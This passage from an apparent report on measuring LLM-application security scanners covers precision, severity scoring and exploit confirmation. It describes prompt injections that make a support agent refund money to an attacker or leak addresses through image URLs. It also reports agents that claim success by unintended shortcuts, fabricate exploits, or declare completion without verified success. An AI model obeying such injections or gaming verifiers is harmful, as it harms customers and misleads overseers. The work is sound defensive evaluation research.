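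Kim and colleagues inspected the language-model findings and judged them to be real attack surface, places where an attack could enter. One skill loads code from an outside website, which an attacker might tamper with. Another connects to any web address it receives. All 17 skills had at least one finding, so the researchers concluded they could not define a conventional set of safe skills.

They used a paired comparison instead. A language model adds hidden malicious behaviour to a skill, and a scanner gets credit only for detecting the addition. Two of the conventional scanners get credit if they produce a finding that they didn't produce for the original skill. Language-model scanners write free-form reports, so a judge model compares each report with a record of the addition. On the 76 modified skills from the strongest attacking model, GPT-5.4 detected 87% of the additions, while the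 two conventional scanners detected 8% and 9%.

This is a sensible way to measure recall, since a scanner gets no credit for warnings it would have given anyway. But it doesn't measure precision, because the comparison ignores all findings about the original skill, right or wrong. A scanner could make 50 baseless findings about every skill and get the same score.

Whether the original findings are real therefore still matters, and the evidence that they are is fairly weak. Kim and colleagues give examples but don't give a protocol for their inspection. They also argue that the findings reflect real risk because all four language-model scanners averaged between 6 and 10 findings per skill. But similar totals don't show that the scanners reported the same problems. Three of the four are GPT models, and the researchers trained the fourth on GPT-5.4's reasoning, so all four may share tendencies.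 A model that tends to list risks may well produce about eight for any skill.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the claim. The fourth scanner, a small model that can run locally, raised only 8 unsupported alarms on 100 marketplace skills labelled clean. If ordinary skills nearly always contain something this scanner reports, it should have flagged far more of them. Perhaps the marketplace skills were simpler, or the researchers counted alarms more strictly for those skills.

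Kim and colleagues also calculate a precision of 60.9% for this scanner, or 67 / (67 + 43). The scanner detected 67 of the 76 additions. It also flagged 43 of the 221 cases that the researchers treat as safe, each of which pairs an original skill with one of 13 attack categories. They call the result a strict lower bound because many of the 43 findings describe weaknesses that a leading model would also flag.

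That reasoning is weak. Agreement with another model isn't proof, and some of the 43 look wrong by the paper's own standard, that a scanner should flag behaviour outside a skill's declared purpose. Fifteen are for "information gathering", which the paper defines as covert collection of data. Kim and colleagues explain that most of the skills read system information as part of their declared workflow. If so, the collection is neither covert nor outside the skill's purpose.

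The calculation also leaves out 912 combinations that pair a modified skill with a category other than that of its added content, because their correct labels are unclear. The modified skills keep most of their original content, so many of the same alarms would probably recur. If the scanner flagged these combinations at the same rate as those of the original skills, and all of these alarms were wrong, precision would be about 23%.

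Kim and colleagues are still right that an absence of findings can't define a safe skill, because the scanner under test would then be graded against its own output. But testers could define safety for one particular weakness, as with the repaired refund tool. For example, they could have people confirm that a skill doesn't secretly send files to an outside server, then count a false alarm only when a scanner reports that it does. Findings about other weaknesses would need their own check.

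### Raising precision by reporting less

A scanner can raise its precision by leaving out its lowest-confidence findings, provided these are wrong more often than the rest. If Scanner A reported only its three highest-confidence findings, and they described three different listed vulnerabilities, its precision would be 100% and its recall 15%. Precision is undefined for a scanner that reports nothing, because the formula becomes 0/0.

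A filter can remove more correct findings than wrong ones and still raise precision. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested a filter on ordinary web applications built for security training. They prepared 200 test cases, of which 87 were real attacks. Burp Suite, a conventional web scanner, flagged 91 cases, 70 of them correctly. A language model, GLM-4, then read the application's response to each flagged request and rejected the findings it considered false alarms.

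| | Correct findings | Wrong findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite alone | 70 | 21 | 77% | 80% |
| After the filter | 54 | 11 | 83% | 62% |

The filter removed 16 correct findings and 10 wrong ones. Precision rose because these were 48% of all the wrong findings but only 23% of the correct ones. All 10 wrong findings it removed concerned SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The filter also removed 13 of the 18 correct SQL injection findings, because the database's error messages can look similar whether or not an attack has worked. The benefit is uncertain because there were only 21 wrong findings to begin with, and Sun and colleagues put the 95% interval for the share removed at 19% to 76%.

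Filtering whole groups of findings was worse than filtering case by case. Burp Suite groups its findings by web address, and when the models gave one verdict per group, they could reject a wrong finding only by also rejecting the correct ones grouped with it. Several models kept 45 correct findings and 12 wrong ones, which is worse on both counts.

A scanner may also be designed to report fewer findings. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol both in OpenAI's general coding tool and in Codex Security, which is designed for security reviews. Codex Security returned empty reports for 72 of the 265 vulnerable changes and had a recall of 48%, while the general tool returned 41 empty reports and had a recall of 56%. Codex Security's findings may have been more precise, but nobody checked the unmatched ones, so the study shows only the loss in recall. Some scanners go further and report only the weaknesses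 they have exploited.

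## Critical recall: the share of the most serious vulnerabilities found

Critical recall is recall computed only on the vulnerabilities in the reference set that the testers rated critical:

critical recall = critical vulnerabilities found / critical vulnerabilities in the reference set

The support agent has 5 critical vulnerabilities. Scanner A found 2 of them, so its critical recall is 40%. Scanner B found 4, so its critical recall is 80%. But A has the higher overall recall across all 20 vulnerabilities, 70% to B's 45%.

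The scanners found seven vulnerabilities in common, so B found only two that A missed. Those two must be critical, because B found two more critical vulnerabilities than A. The seven that only A found are all less serious. Neither scanner found the fifth critical vulnerability.

A similar reversal occurred in a test on ordinary code. *Proof, Not Promises* describes a benchmarking tool from the payments company Block, in which testers mark each known vulnerability as one that a scanner must, should or may find. Block ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a deliberately vulnerable application, three times with each of three prompts. The application had 34 listed vulnerabilities, 13 of them marked "must".

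| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Recall on the "must" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 91% | 85% | 92% |
| Exploit-proof | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Carlini-slim | 74% | 85% | 100% |

The default prompt had the best precision and tied for the best recall, but it found the smallest share of the most serious vulnerabilities. The whole gap comes from one flaw, which lets an attacker log in with an unsigned token. Block's text and printed results are inconsistent about how often each prompt found this flaw. The printed results seem to show that the default prompt found it in one run of three and the exploit-proof prompt in two. If so, the two prompts' average critical recall would differ by less than 3 percentage points.

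### Severity has to come from the reference set

Many scanners attach a severity label to each finding, but using these labels to decide which vulnerabilities count as critical would be a mistake. A scanner can't label a vulnerability it missed, so its critical recall would always be 100%.

Pooling the labels of several scanners doesn't solve the problem. Suppose testers count a vulnerability as critical if either A or B labels it critical. A gives that label to everything it found, while B gives it only to the four critical vulnerabilities it found. The pool then contains 16 vulnerabilities, A's 14 and the 2 that only B found. A would take the lead, with 14/16 (88%) to B's 9/16 (56%), just by labeling all its findings critical.

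Labels can also vary when nobody is trying to game the measure. dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, gives an example from NeuroSploit, a tool that uses language models to attack ordinary web applications. In the test application, anyone who registered as a customer could read every user's record, including the administrator's password and a working API key. NeuroSploit scored this flaw 9.1 out of 10 in one run and 3.1 in another, which added a model to judge the evidence. The finding's text contained the proof, but the severity calculation used a separate evidence field, which was empty. After dos Santos fixed this, the score returned to 9.1.

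A scanner's labels still matter to a developer who reads only the findings labelled critical. Testers can separately measure the share of critical vulnerabilities that the scanner both found and labelled critical. If A had labelled one of the two critical vulnerabilities it found as medium, this share would be 1/5, or 20%.

### How testers assign severity

Severity ratings usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a base score from 0 to 10. Part of the score reflects how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or needs a victim to do something. The rest reflects the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems connected to it. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

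CVSS wasn't designed for software that chooses its own actions. OWASP, a non-profit security community, has therefore proposed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March, and Spektion, a security vendor, still described the system as early-stage in mid-2026. AIVSS adds an uplift to the CVSS base score:

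uplift = (10 − base) × (F / 10) × T  
AIVSS score = (base + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it keeps memories between sessions. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if the application has little or no protection against the attack, 0.83 if it has partial protection, and 0.67 if it has strong protection.

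In one of OWASP's examples, a customer's message passes through one agent and crashes others behind it. The base score is 7.1 and F is 8, so with a working exploit and no protection, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25. This raises the score to 9.4 and moves the flaw from high to critical.

Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. With the same F and the default values of T and M, any flaw with a base score of 5.4 or more becomes critical. Most of the reference set for a very autonomous agent could therefore be critical, and testers would learn little from critical recall that they had not already learned from total recall.

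The protection factor M has the opposite effect. The base score and uplift can't add up to more than 10, so a flaw with partial protection scores at most 8.3 and can never be critical, even if attackers are already exploiting it. OWASP's definition of partial protection includes measures that are incomplete or untested against realistic attacks. An unreliable filter in front of the whole application could therefore leave the application with no critical vulnerabilities, and critical recall would be undefined. It seems better to leave M at 1 when measuring scanners.

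Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do, using categories instead of a formula. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's existing severity ratings to AI. In the published classification, a prompt injection is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is Important.

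The two schemes differ most in how they treat the behaviour of the model itself. Microsoft decides whether reports of harmful content, such as hate speech or weapons instructions, are in scope for investigation, but gives them no severity rating. It also doesn't count extracting the developer's hidden instructions as a vulnerability. If a reference set is rated this way, a scanner that specialises in jailbreaks might have no critical vulnerabilities to find. OWASP does score such behaviour. In one of its examples, an attacker gradually manipulates an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. This vulnerability has a base score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. Testers who report critical recall should therefore state which scheme they used.

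### The same prompt injection in two applications

Suppose the online shop runs two LLM applications on the same model and the same help pages. One is a chatbot that can only answer questions. The other is the support agent, which also works through tickets overnight and can issue refunds. An attacker edits a help page and hides in it an instruction to refund another customer's order to the attacker's gift card. The model follows the instruction in both applications.

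The injection makes the chatbot write that it has issued a refund, which may confuse the customer who reads it, but no money moves. In the support agent, the same injection triggers a call to the refund tool, and the attacker gets the money. Microsoft's rules rate the injection Critical in the support agent because it performs a privileged action on another user's behalf without anyone having to click. If an employee had to approve each refund, the rating would be Important. Neither rating applies to the injection in the chatbot.

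The model has the same weakness in both cases, but the severity depends on what the application allows the model to do. If the refund tool could pay only to the card used for the order, the injection would do much less harm. Severity also depends on the data exposed. Microsoft rates a flaw that reveals other users' inputs as Important if those inputs are confidential and Low if they are not.

OWASP's examples show a similar gap. The attack on the assistant that gives inaccurate answers and has no relevant tools has a base score of 2.1, while an injection into an agent with access to internal code-generation tools scores 9.4. However, OWASP also rates the first attack as harder to carry out, so the tools don't account for the whole difference.

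Testers therefore can't copy severities from a general list of weaknesses. They have to rate each vulnerability in the application where it occurs, and rate it again when the application's permissions change. Suppose the shop gives the support agent a new tool, and an injection that B missed becomes critical as a result. B's critical recall would fall from 80% (4 of 5) to 67% (4 of 6), even though B finds the same vulnerabilities as before.

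### Rating by type or by demonstrated effect

Dos Santos's September 2026 study shows how much severity ratings can change when they depend on evidence. NeuroSploit normally used a language model to judge severity. Dos Santos added Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, to judge what the evidence for each finding demonstrated. The target was an ordinary web application with 13 planted vulnerabilities.

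In the first test, NeuroSploit without Jev found 10 of the 13 and rated five findings critical. With Jev it found 9 and rated two critical. dos Santos then changed the tool, partly to fix the empty evidence field, and tested both versions again:

| Severity | Without Jev | With Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 8 |
| Low | 10 | 6 |
| Informational | 5 | 5 |

Three findings fell from critical to high. The language model had rated them critical because they were SQL injections, but the evidence showed that the attacker's input had reached the database's command interpreter, not that any data had come out. Four other findings rose from low to high because their descriptions contained passwords or other sensitive data. These seven changes don't fully explain the table. If both runs reported the same 22 findings, two others must have risen from high to critical, which dos Santos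 doesn't mention.

The study is a weak test of Jev. Each version ran once on one target, and the tool also changed in other ways between the two tests, so those changes or random variation could explain much of the difference. dos Santos acknowledges this and calls the study exploratory. The study gives examples of how a rating based on type can differ from one based on evidence, but not a reliable estimate of how often the two differ.

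Testers building a reference set should rate each vulnerability by what an attacker could achieve with it in the target, check this themselves, and keep that rating however far each scanner gets. Rating by type would make every SQL injection critical, including one that exposes only a public list of products. Rating by what a scanner demonstrated would underrate flaws that the scanner didn't pursue, because an attacker who can send commands to a database interpreter can often get data out with more effort. NeuroSploit's reports at least give demonstrated and potential severity separately.

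### How little five vulnerabilities can show

Most applications have few critical vulnerabilities, so critical recall is usually based on a small number of cases. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this makes it. With p the measured recall, n the number of critical vulnerabilities, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 12% to 77% for A's 2 out of 5 and from about 38% to 96% for B's 4 out of 5, so the two overlap widely. Even a scanner that found all five would have an interval starting at 57%.

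B found two critical vulnerabilities that A missed, and A found none that B missed, but two equally good scanners would produce a split this uneven about half the time. The reversal between A and B is therefore very weak evidence that B is better at finding critical vulnerabilities in general. B did find more of them in this application, and the application's developer may only need to know that.

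Testing on more vulnerabilities would make the scanners easier to tell apart. If A found 20 of 50 and B found 40 of 50, the intervals would be about 28% to 54% and 67% to 89%, with no overlap. Testers usually have to combine several applications to get that many. The intervals also assume that the vulnerabilities are a random sample of those the scanner will encounter, which is rarely true of a list that testers planted or selected. A statistically insignificant difference does not prove that two scanners are equal. Conde and colleagues make this point about comparisons based on a few repeated runs, and it applies equally to comparisons based on a few vulnerabilities.

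A single change of rating can also move the result a long way. A missed three of the five critical vulnerabilities. If the testers decide that one of these is only high, A's critical recall rises from 2/5 to 2/4, or 50%. The effect on B depends on which one it is:

| Vulnerability rerated from critical to high | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| The one that neither scanner found | 50% | 100% |
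| One that only B found | 50% | 75% |

Moving a score from 9.0 to 8.9 could cause such a change. The testers should therefore settle the ratings before they see any scanner's results, and more than one person should make them. Block's tool records who approved each entry and can recalculate the scores using only entries that at least two people approved. If the ranking changes, it depended on one person's judgement. Block couldn't run this check in its own test because one person wrote the annotations.

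### Minor flaws that combine into a critical attack

Suppose the support agent's reference set contains three minor entries:

- The agent follows instructions hidden in support tickets.
- The account lookup tool returns the customer's full address when the agent needs only the name.
- The chat window loads images from any web address.

An attacker could write a ticket that tells the agent to look up a customer and put the customer's address into an image URL. When the chat window loads the image, it sends the address to the attacker's server. The combination steals another user's data, possibly without a click, which would make it Critical under Microsoft's rules, but the list has no entry for it.

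A scanner would get no credit in critical recall for reporting all three flaws or for carrying out the whole attack. Under the one-to-one matching that Conde and colleagues use, a finding that covered the whole attack could count for only one of the three minor entries.

dos Santos describes a real chain of this kind. NeuroSploit used the leaked administrator password to log in, opened the administration panel, and then ran its own code by uploading a report template. Neither the takeover nor the code execution was among the 13 planted vulnerabilities. In this case the first step was already critical by itself, so the list did at least include one serious flaw from the chain.

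Testers can add known chains to the reference set as separate critical entries, but they can't list every chain because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of flaws. Critical recall is therefore most reliable for attacks that depend on one serious flaw.

### Severity-weighted recall

Critical recall ignores everything below the critical band. A scanner gets the same score whether it finds all the high-severity vulnerabilities or none. Severity-weighted recall includes every vulnerability but gives the serious ones more weight:

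severity-weighted recall = total weight of the vulnerabilities found / total weight of the reference set

Conde and colleagues give 50 points for each critical vulnerability found, 30 for high, 15 for medium and 3 for low. They report the sum rather than a share of the points available, so their scores can't be compared between targets with different lists of vulnerabilities. Dividing the sum by the total points available gives severity-weighted recall.

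The result depends heavily on the weights. A found 2 critical vulnerabilities and 12 others, and B found 4 critical ones and 5 others. Using these points, their severity-weighted recall would be as follows if the 15 others all had the same severity:

| Severity of the 15 others | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Low (3 points) | 46% | 73% |
| Medium (15 points) | 59% | 58% |
| High (30 points) | 66% | 50% |

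B leads only if a critical vulnerability counts for more than 3.5 times as much as one of the others. With these points, a critical vulnerability is worth about 17 low ones, and Conde and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping is "only one possible choice". Weighted recall also has to assume that steps in severity can be compared, but there is no natural unit for comparing them. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

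Weighted recall uses more of the data than critical recall, and it changes less when a vulnerability moves from just above a severity boundary to just below it. Testers who use it should choose the weights in advance and report the number of vulnerabilities found in each severity band. Without those counts, a reader can't tell whether a scanner that scored 60% missed many minor vulnerabilities or a few severe ones.

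Weighting vulnerabilities by severity changed which tool ranked first in both studies that used it, though neither study focused on LLM applications. When Conde and colleagues tested AI penetration-testing agents, Claude Code had the best balance of precision and recall, but PentAGI had the highest severity score. PentAGI also produced the most false positives, which don't affect the severity score.

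The other study is a small Stanford course project by Ho, in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models each had 30 minutes to attack a business website with 11 known vulnerabilities and a simulated water-treatment plant with 10. Over all eight runs, the models found 28 of 84 possible matches, or 33.3%. Weighted by severity, the figure was 71 of 220 points, or 32.3%. The weights seem to make almost no difference, but on the website they reversed the order of the two best models:

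| Model | Website vulnerabilities found | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 63.6% | 75.0% |

The weighted percentages correspond to 19 and 21 of 28 points. The two-point lead is smaller than the average weight of one vulnerability on the website (about 2.5 points), and each model ran only once. As with A and B, the ranking does reverse on this test, but the reversal is weak evidence about which model is better.

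Ho also measured the harm the models did while testing, which neither critical recall nor weighted recall includes. Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 vulnerabilities in the water-treatment plant, but the plant passed only 17% of the checks on whether it was working properly during the run. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeated views of the same record. The other two models, from Google and Qwen, exposed no personal records and kept both targets running, but neither model found more than one vulnerability in either target.

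## Exploit confirmation: from potential weakness to demonstrated effect

Recall, precision and critical recall all count a real vulnerability that a scanner describes, even if nobody has shown that an attack on it works. To measure exploit confirmation, testers first have to decide what counts as enough evidence that an attack worked.

### From a pattern to a repeated effect

Suppose a scanner reports that an attacker can hide an instruction in a support ticket and make the shop's agent refund another customer's order to the attacker's gift card. The evidence could be anything from a guess about the design to a refund that happens again on request:

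| Evidence | What it consists of | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pattern | The agent reads tickets and has a refund tool | Ticket text may never reach the model while it can issue refunds |
| Traced path | The code passes ticket text to the model, and the model's output can call the refund tool | The model may ignore the instruction |
| Agreement | The model replies that it will issue the refund | It may never call the tool |
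| Tool call | A log shows a call to the refund tool with the attacker's card | The payment service may reject the call |
| Changed state | A program outside the scanner finds the refund in the payment records | An earlier test may have caused it |
| Repeated result | The testers reset the shop, replay the attack and find the refund again | The real shop may differ from the test copy |

A scanner can skip some of these steps. One that only sends prompts never traces a path through the code. A model may call the refund tool while telling the customer that it has refused the refund.

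A finding is a potential weakness when only a pattern or an argument supports it and no security effect has been demonstrated. It becomes a confirmed exploit when the effect has occurred in the running application and an external verifier, a check run outside the scanner, has established that it did. In the refund example, the tool call alone isn't enough; the payment records must also change. A data leak can take effect earlier, in the agent's reply. If the reply contains another customer's address, the harm is done once the attacker can read it, and the verifier only has to check that the model didn't make the address up.

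Researchers set different thresholds for calling a flaw confirmed, partly because they have different material to work with. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on the ClawHub marketplace. They call a flaw "confirmed" when a human reviewer judges from the code that it is real, which counts only as a traced path in the table above. They call it "exploited" when a harmless test payload ran through it. Reading the code of every flagged skill was feasible, but running them all would have been much harder.

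Gandhi and colleagues also call a finding "confirmed" when human analysts uphold it, and analysts upheld 53 of their scanner's findings. The team then built a working attack for each of the 41 vulnerabilities behind these findings. The second number is lower apparently because several findings describe the same flaw.

A demonstrated effect can be large or small. Lee and Brumley (2026) tested this on ordinary software in *ExploitBench*. They gave language models 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches, and checked separately for each of 16 steps towards full control. The table shows two of the models and how many bugs each took to each stage in at least one of three runs.

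| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| Got past the sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 confirmed 66% of the bugs if triggering a bug counts as confirmation, but none if confirmation requires running the attacker's code. Anyone who reports "confirmed" vulnerabilities therefore needs to state which effect they observed.

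### Checking the result from outside

Checking the target's state suits attacks that change something. For the refund, a program can compare the payment records before and after the attack, and the result doesn't depend on what the model or the scanner writes. But someone has to specify the outcome in advance. Liang and colleagues required such a check for every vulnerability in their benchmark, and they acknowledge that each check covers a single outcome. If an attack made the support agent issue store credit instead of a refund, a verifier that read only the refund records would miss it.

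For attacks that read data, testers can plant a secret, such as a random string in another customer's record, and check whether the scanner can produce it. The scanner can't guess the string, so a false claim that it has broken in will fail the check. In one of the AgentXploit tasks, the verifier checks that the scanner has saved a string, and that the string has the right format and matches the one in the target. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that exploit software, generates a unique string for the same purpose.

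The secret string has to be new for each run. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes two runs that counted as successes although the agent never carried out the intended attack. In one, the model called the challenge "well-known" and produced the secret from its own reasoning. In the other, the agent retrieved a published solution that contained the secret, and learned how the attack worked without performing any of the steps on the target.

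A captured secret also shows that the attacker got in, but not how. *ExploitGym* (2026), another benchmark on ordinary software, therefore adds a language-model judge, which reads the full record of each attack and checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability or took a shortcut, such as an easier flaw or a known public exploit. This seems a good use for a judge, because it can only take credit away, and even a lenient judge can't pass an attempt that didn't capture the secret.

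A judge is much less reliable when it has only the code to go on. Li and colleagues tried one on 848 skills that their detector had flagged for passing an agent's input to a dangerous operation. They compared its verdicts with those of their human reviewers:

| What the judge read | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines around the dangerous operation | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| The whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

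When given more code, the judge made somewhat fewer false confirmations but missed over a third of the flaws the reviewers considered real. Li and colleagues decided that no automatic method was precise enough, so they reviewed every case by hand.

People can recognise an attack that nobody planned for, but they are slow and they disagree too. Two of the researchers independently labelled all 848 skills, and their agreement was 0.645 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement the team examined was about whether the agent or the person who deployed the skill controlled a certain setting. That determines whether an attacker could influence the setting, and running the attack can often answer that question.

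### From a recovered path to a working exploit

AgentXploit has one agent to find attack paths in the code and a second to exploit them. Liang and colleagues tested the two stages separately and together on their 72 published vulnerabilities, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Test | Direct paths (59) | Indirect paths (13) | All (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only: path recovered | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
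| Exploitation only, with the vulnerability supplied | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| Both: path found and exploit confirmed | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |

In the combined test, an exploit counted only if it matched a path the first agent had reported for the same vulnerability. Otherwise the scanner could have received credit for describing one flaw and exploiting an easier one.

Multiplying the first two overall percentages gives 63%, not 59.3%. They describe different tasks, because the exploitation test includes vulnerabilities that the first agent couldn't find and supplies a correct description of each one. The initial run of the combined test shows directly how many findings became exploits. The first agent recovered 52 of the 72 paths, and the second exploited 43 of those:

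share found and confirmed = share found × share of those confirmed  
43/72 = 52/72 × 43/52, or 60% = 72% × 83%

The scanner recovered 52 paths and exploited 35 of the 44 direct ones (80%). When Liang and colleagues gave it a description of the vulnerability, it exploited 91.5% of direct paths, so its own notes were probably less useful. It exploited all 8 of the indirect paths it recovered, compared with 71.8% of indirect paths when it was given a description. Eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the indirect paths that are easiest to find may also be the easiest to exploit.

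The remaining 9 paths were real vulnerabilities that the scanner described correctly but failed to exploit. If it had reported only confirmed exploits, its recall in this run would have fallen from 72% to 60%.

Liang and colleagues also gave the same task to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and recorded why each of its 216 runs ended:

| How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirmed an exploit | 83 | 38.4% |
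| Codex declared completion without verified success | 92 | 42.6% |
| Codex used up its budget | 29 | 13.4% |
| A tool or the target failed | 12 | 5.6% |

Counting every declaration of completion as a success would have put the success rate at 81% instead of 38%. That is the worst case, since an agent may declare completion because it has finished looking, not because it thinks the attack worked.

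Codex had budget left in 88 of those 92 runs, typically about 42% of it. When Liang and colleagues quadrupled the budget and told Codex to continue until it succeeded or the budget ran out, its success rate rose to 45.8%. With more time or persistence, Codex could therefore have produced some of the exploits it had initially failed to produce.

### Reading skills and running them

Li and colleagues' study assessed skills both by reviewing their code and by having an agent use them. Of the 848 flagged skills, reviewers judged 315 (37%) to have a real flaw in their own code. The team tried to exploit 22 such flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21.

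We can infer little about flagged skills in general from that 95% success rate. In a random sample of 22 flagged skills, only about 8 would have had real flaws. The researchers chose some of the cases to cover different kinds of flaw. The sandbox also supplied the malicious input to the skill, whereas a real attacker has to get an agent to pass it on.

For a more realistic test, the team ran each of 200 other flagged skills, chosen at random, with a live agent. They placed a harmless payload in outside content that the agent had to process, as in an indirect prompt injection. In three trials per skill the payload was simply part of the data, and another three added an instruction for the agent to pass it on unchanged. The payload ran for 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%).

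In 95 of those 97 cases, however, the agent had copied the attacker's text into a command, and its own command shell executed the text before the skill started. This could have happened with a safe skill, and the reviewers had judged that 56 of the 97 skills did not have the reported flaw.

The researchers then reran the 97 with a tool that starts a program without using a shell. The payload now ran for only 10 skills, all of which the reviewers had judged vulnerable. The results for all 200 were as follows:

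| Result with the live agent | Judged vulnerable (70) | Judged not vulnerable (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Payload ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Payload ran, but not through the skill's flaw | 31 | 56 |
| Payload reached the operation, but required software was missing | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked the payload | 3 | 15 |
| The agent could not reach the operation | 13 | 54 |

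The confirmation rate is 48.5% or 5%, depending on what is being confirmed. The attacker gained control in 97 of the 200 runs, which is what matters to the person running the agent. But the findings were about the skills, and only 10 runs confirmed a finding about a skill. A scanner that counted every executed payload as confirmation would have wrongly attributed a weakness in the agent to 56 skills.

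The live test also did not confirm the flaws in 60 of the 70 skills where they were apparently real. For 13 of these, the test failed only because software the skill needed was missing. The rates would probably also change with another agent. The agent in this test used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. In a pilot with five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused some of the more obvious payloads.

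Suspicious patterns were much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills that depended on a third-party package with a publicly known vulnerability. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable part of the package in only 47 of them (3.0%). The team tried 14 dependency cases in the sandbox and exploited none. A scanner that reported all 1,555 would be right about the package versions, but very few of its findings would be flaws that an attacker could exploit through the agent.

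### Three measures of confirmation

Scanner A marks 11 of its 26 distinct findings as confirmed. The testers reset the support agent, replay each attack and check the effect with their own verifier. They uphold 10 of the 11, of which 9 are in the reference set and 1 is an unlisted vulnerability. Scanner B marks 8 of its 10 findings as confirmed. The testers uphold all 8, each of which is in the reference set.

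Three measures describe these results:

confirmed recall = reference vulnerabilities with an upheld exploit / all reference vulnerabilities  
precision among confirmed findings = upheld exploits / findings marked confirmed  
share marked confirmed = findings marked confirmed / all distinct findings

| Measure | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed recall | 9/20 = 45% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Precision among confirmed findings | 10/11 = 91% | 8/8 = 100% |
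| Share marked confirmed | 11/26 = 42% | 8/10 = 80% |

Confirmed recall can't exceed ordinary recall, because a scanner has to find a vulnerability before exploiting it. A's unlisted exploit doesn't count towards confirmed recall, for the same reason that unlisted findings don't count towards ordinary recall. AgentXploit's 59.3% is a confirmed recall in this sense.

Precision among confirmed findings measures how reliable the scanner's own label is. The difference between A's 91% and B's 100% comes from a single exploit. The 95% intervals are about 62% to 98% for A and 68% to 100% for B, so these counts don't show that B's label is more reliable.

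The share of findings marked confirmed is the easiest of the three to misread, because a scanner can raise it without confirming anything new. If B deleted its two unconfirmed findings, its share would rise from 80% to 100%, but its ordinary recall would fall from 45% to 40% because one of the two describes a real vulnerability. A scanner could also mark every finding as confirmed, so the share means little without the precision of the marked findings.

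Testers can also calculate confirmed recall for critical vulnerabilities alone. Of the five critical vulnerabilities, scanner A confirms one (20%) and scanner B confirms three (60%). Each scanner also found one that it couldn't exploit.

### Effects with the wrong cause

A false confirmation occurs when a scanner marks a finding as confirmed but the reported vulnerability did not produce the effect. Suppose the test copy of the shop contains a file with the database password, which the real shop doesn't have. A scanner reports that the support agent leaks customer records, then finds the password and uses it to read the planted secret directly from the database. The confirmation is false because the agent didn't leak the secret, even though the secret is genuine.

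Tarun Koyalwar examined how AI agents attacked 54 ordinary web applications. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports that some agents succeeded through exposed credentials or leftovers from the benchmark, and that conventional scoring counted these successes as exploits. The models often failed to detect or report that they had used an unintended route, so testers can't rely on the scanner's output to reveal this.

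An attacking agent can also create the weakness that it then exploits. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, tested a scanner of ordinary JavaScript packages. It checks each attack automatically by looking for a concrete effect, such as a call to a planted function or the contents of a planted file. The researchers then reviewed every success by hand:

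| Packages | Automatic successes | Upheld by hand | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 517 with known vulnerabilities | 490 | 433 | 88% |
| 260 recent releases | 84 | 36 | 43% |

Some of the rejected exploits replaced a built-in function with their own version and then attacked that version. Others called internal code that an outsider can't reach, or supplied a type of object that a real attacker couldn't send. In each case the effect occurred, but only because the exploit relied on capabilities that an attacker wouldn't have.

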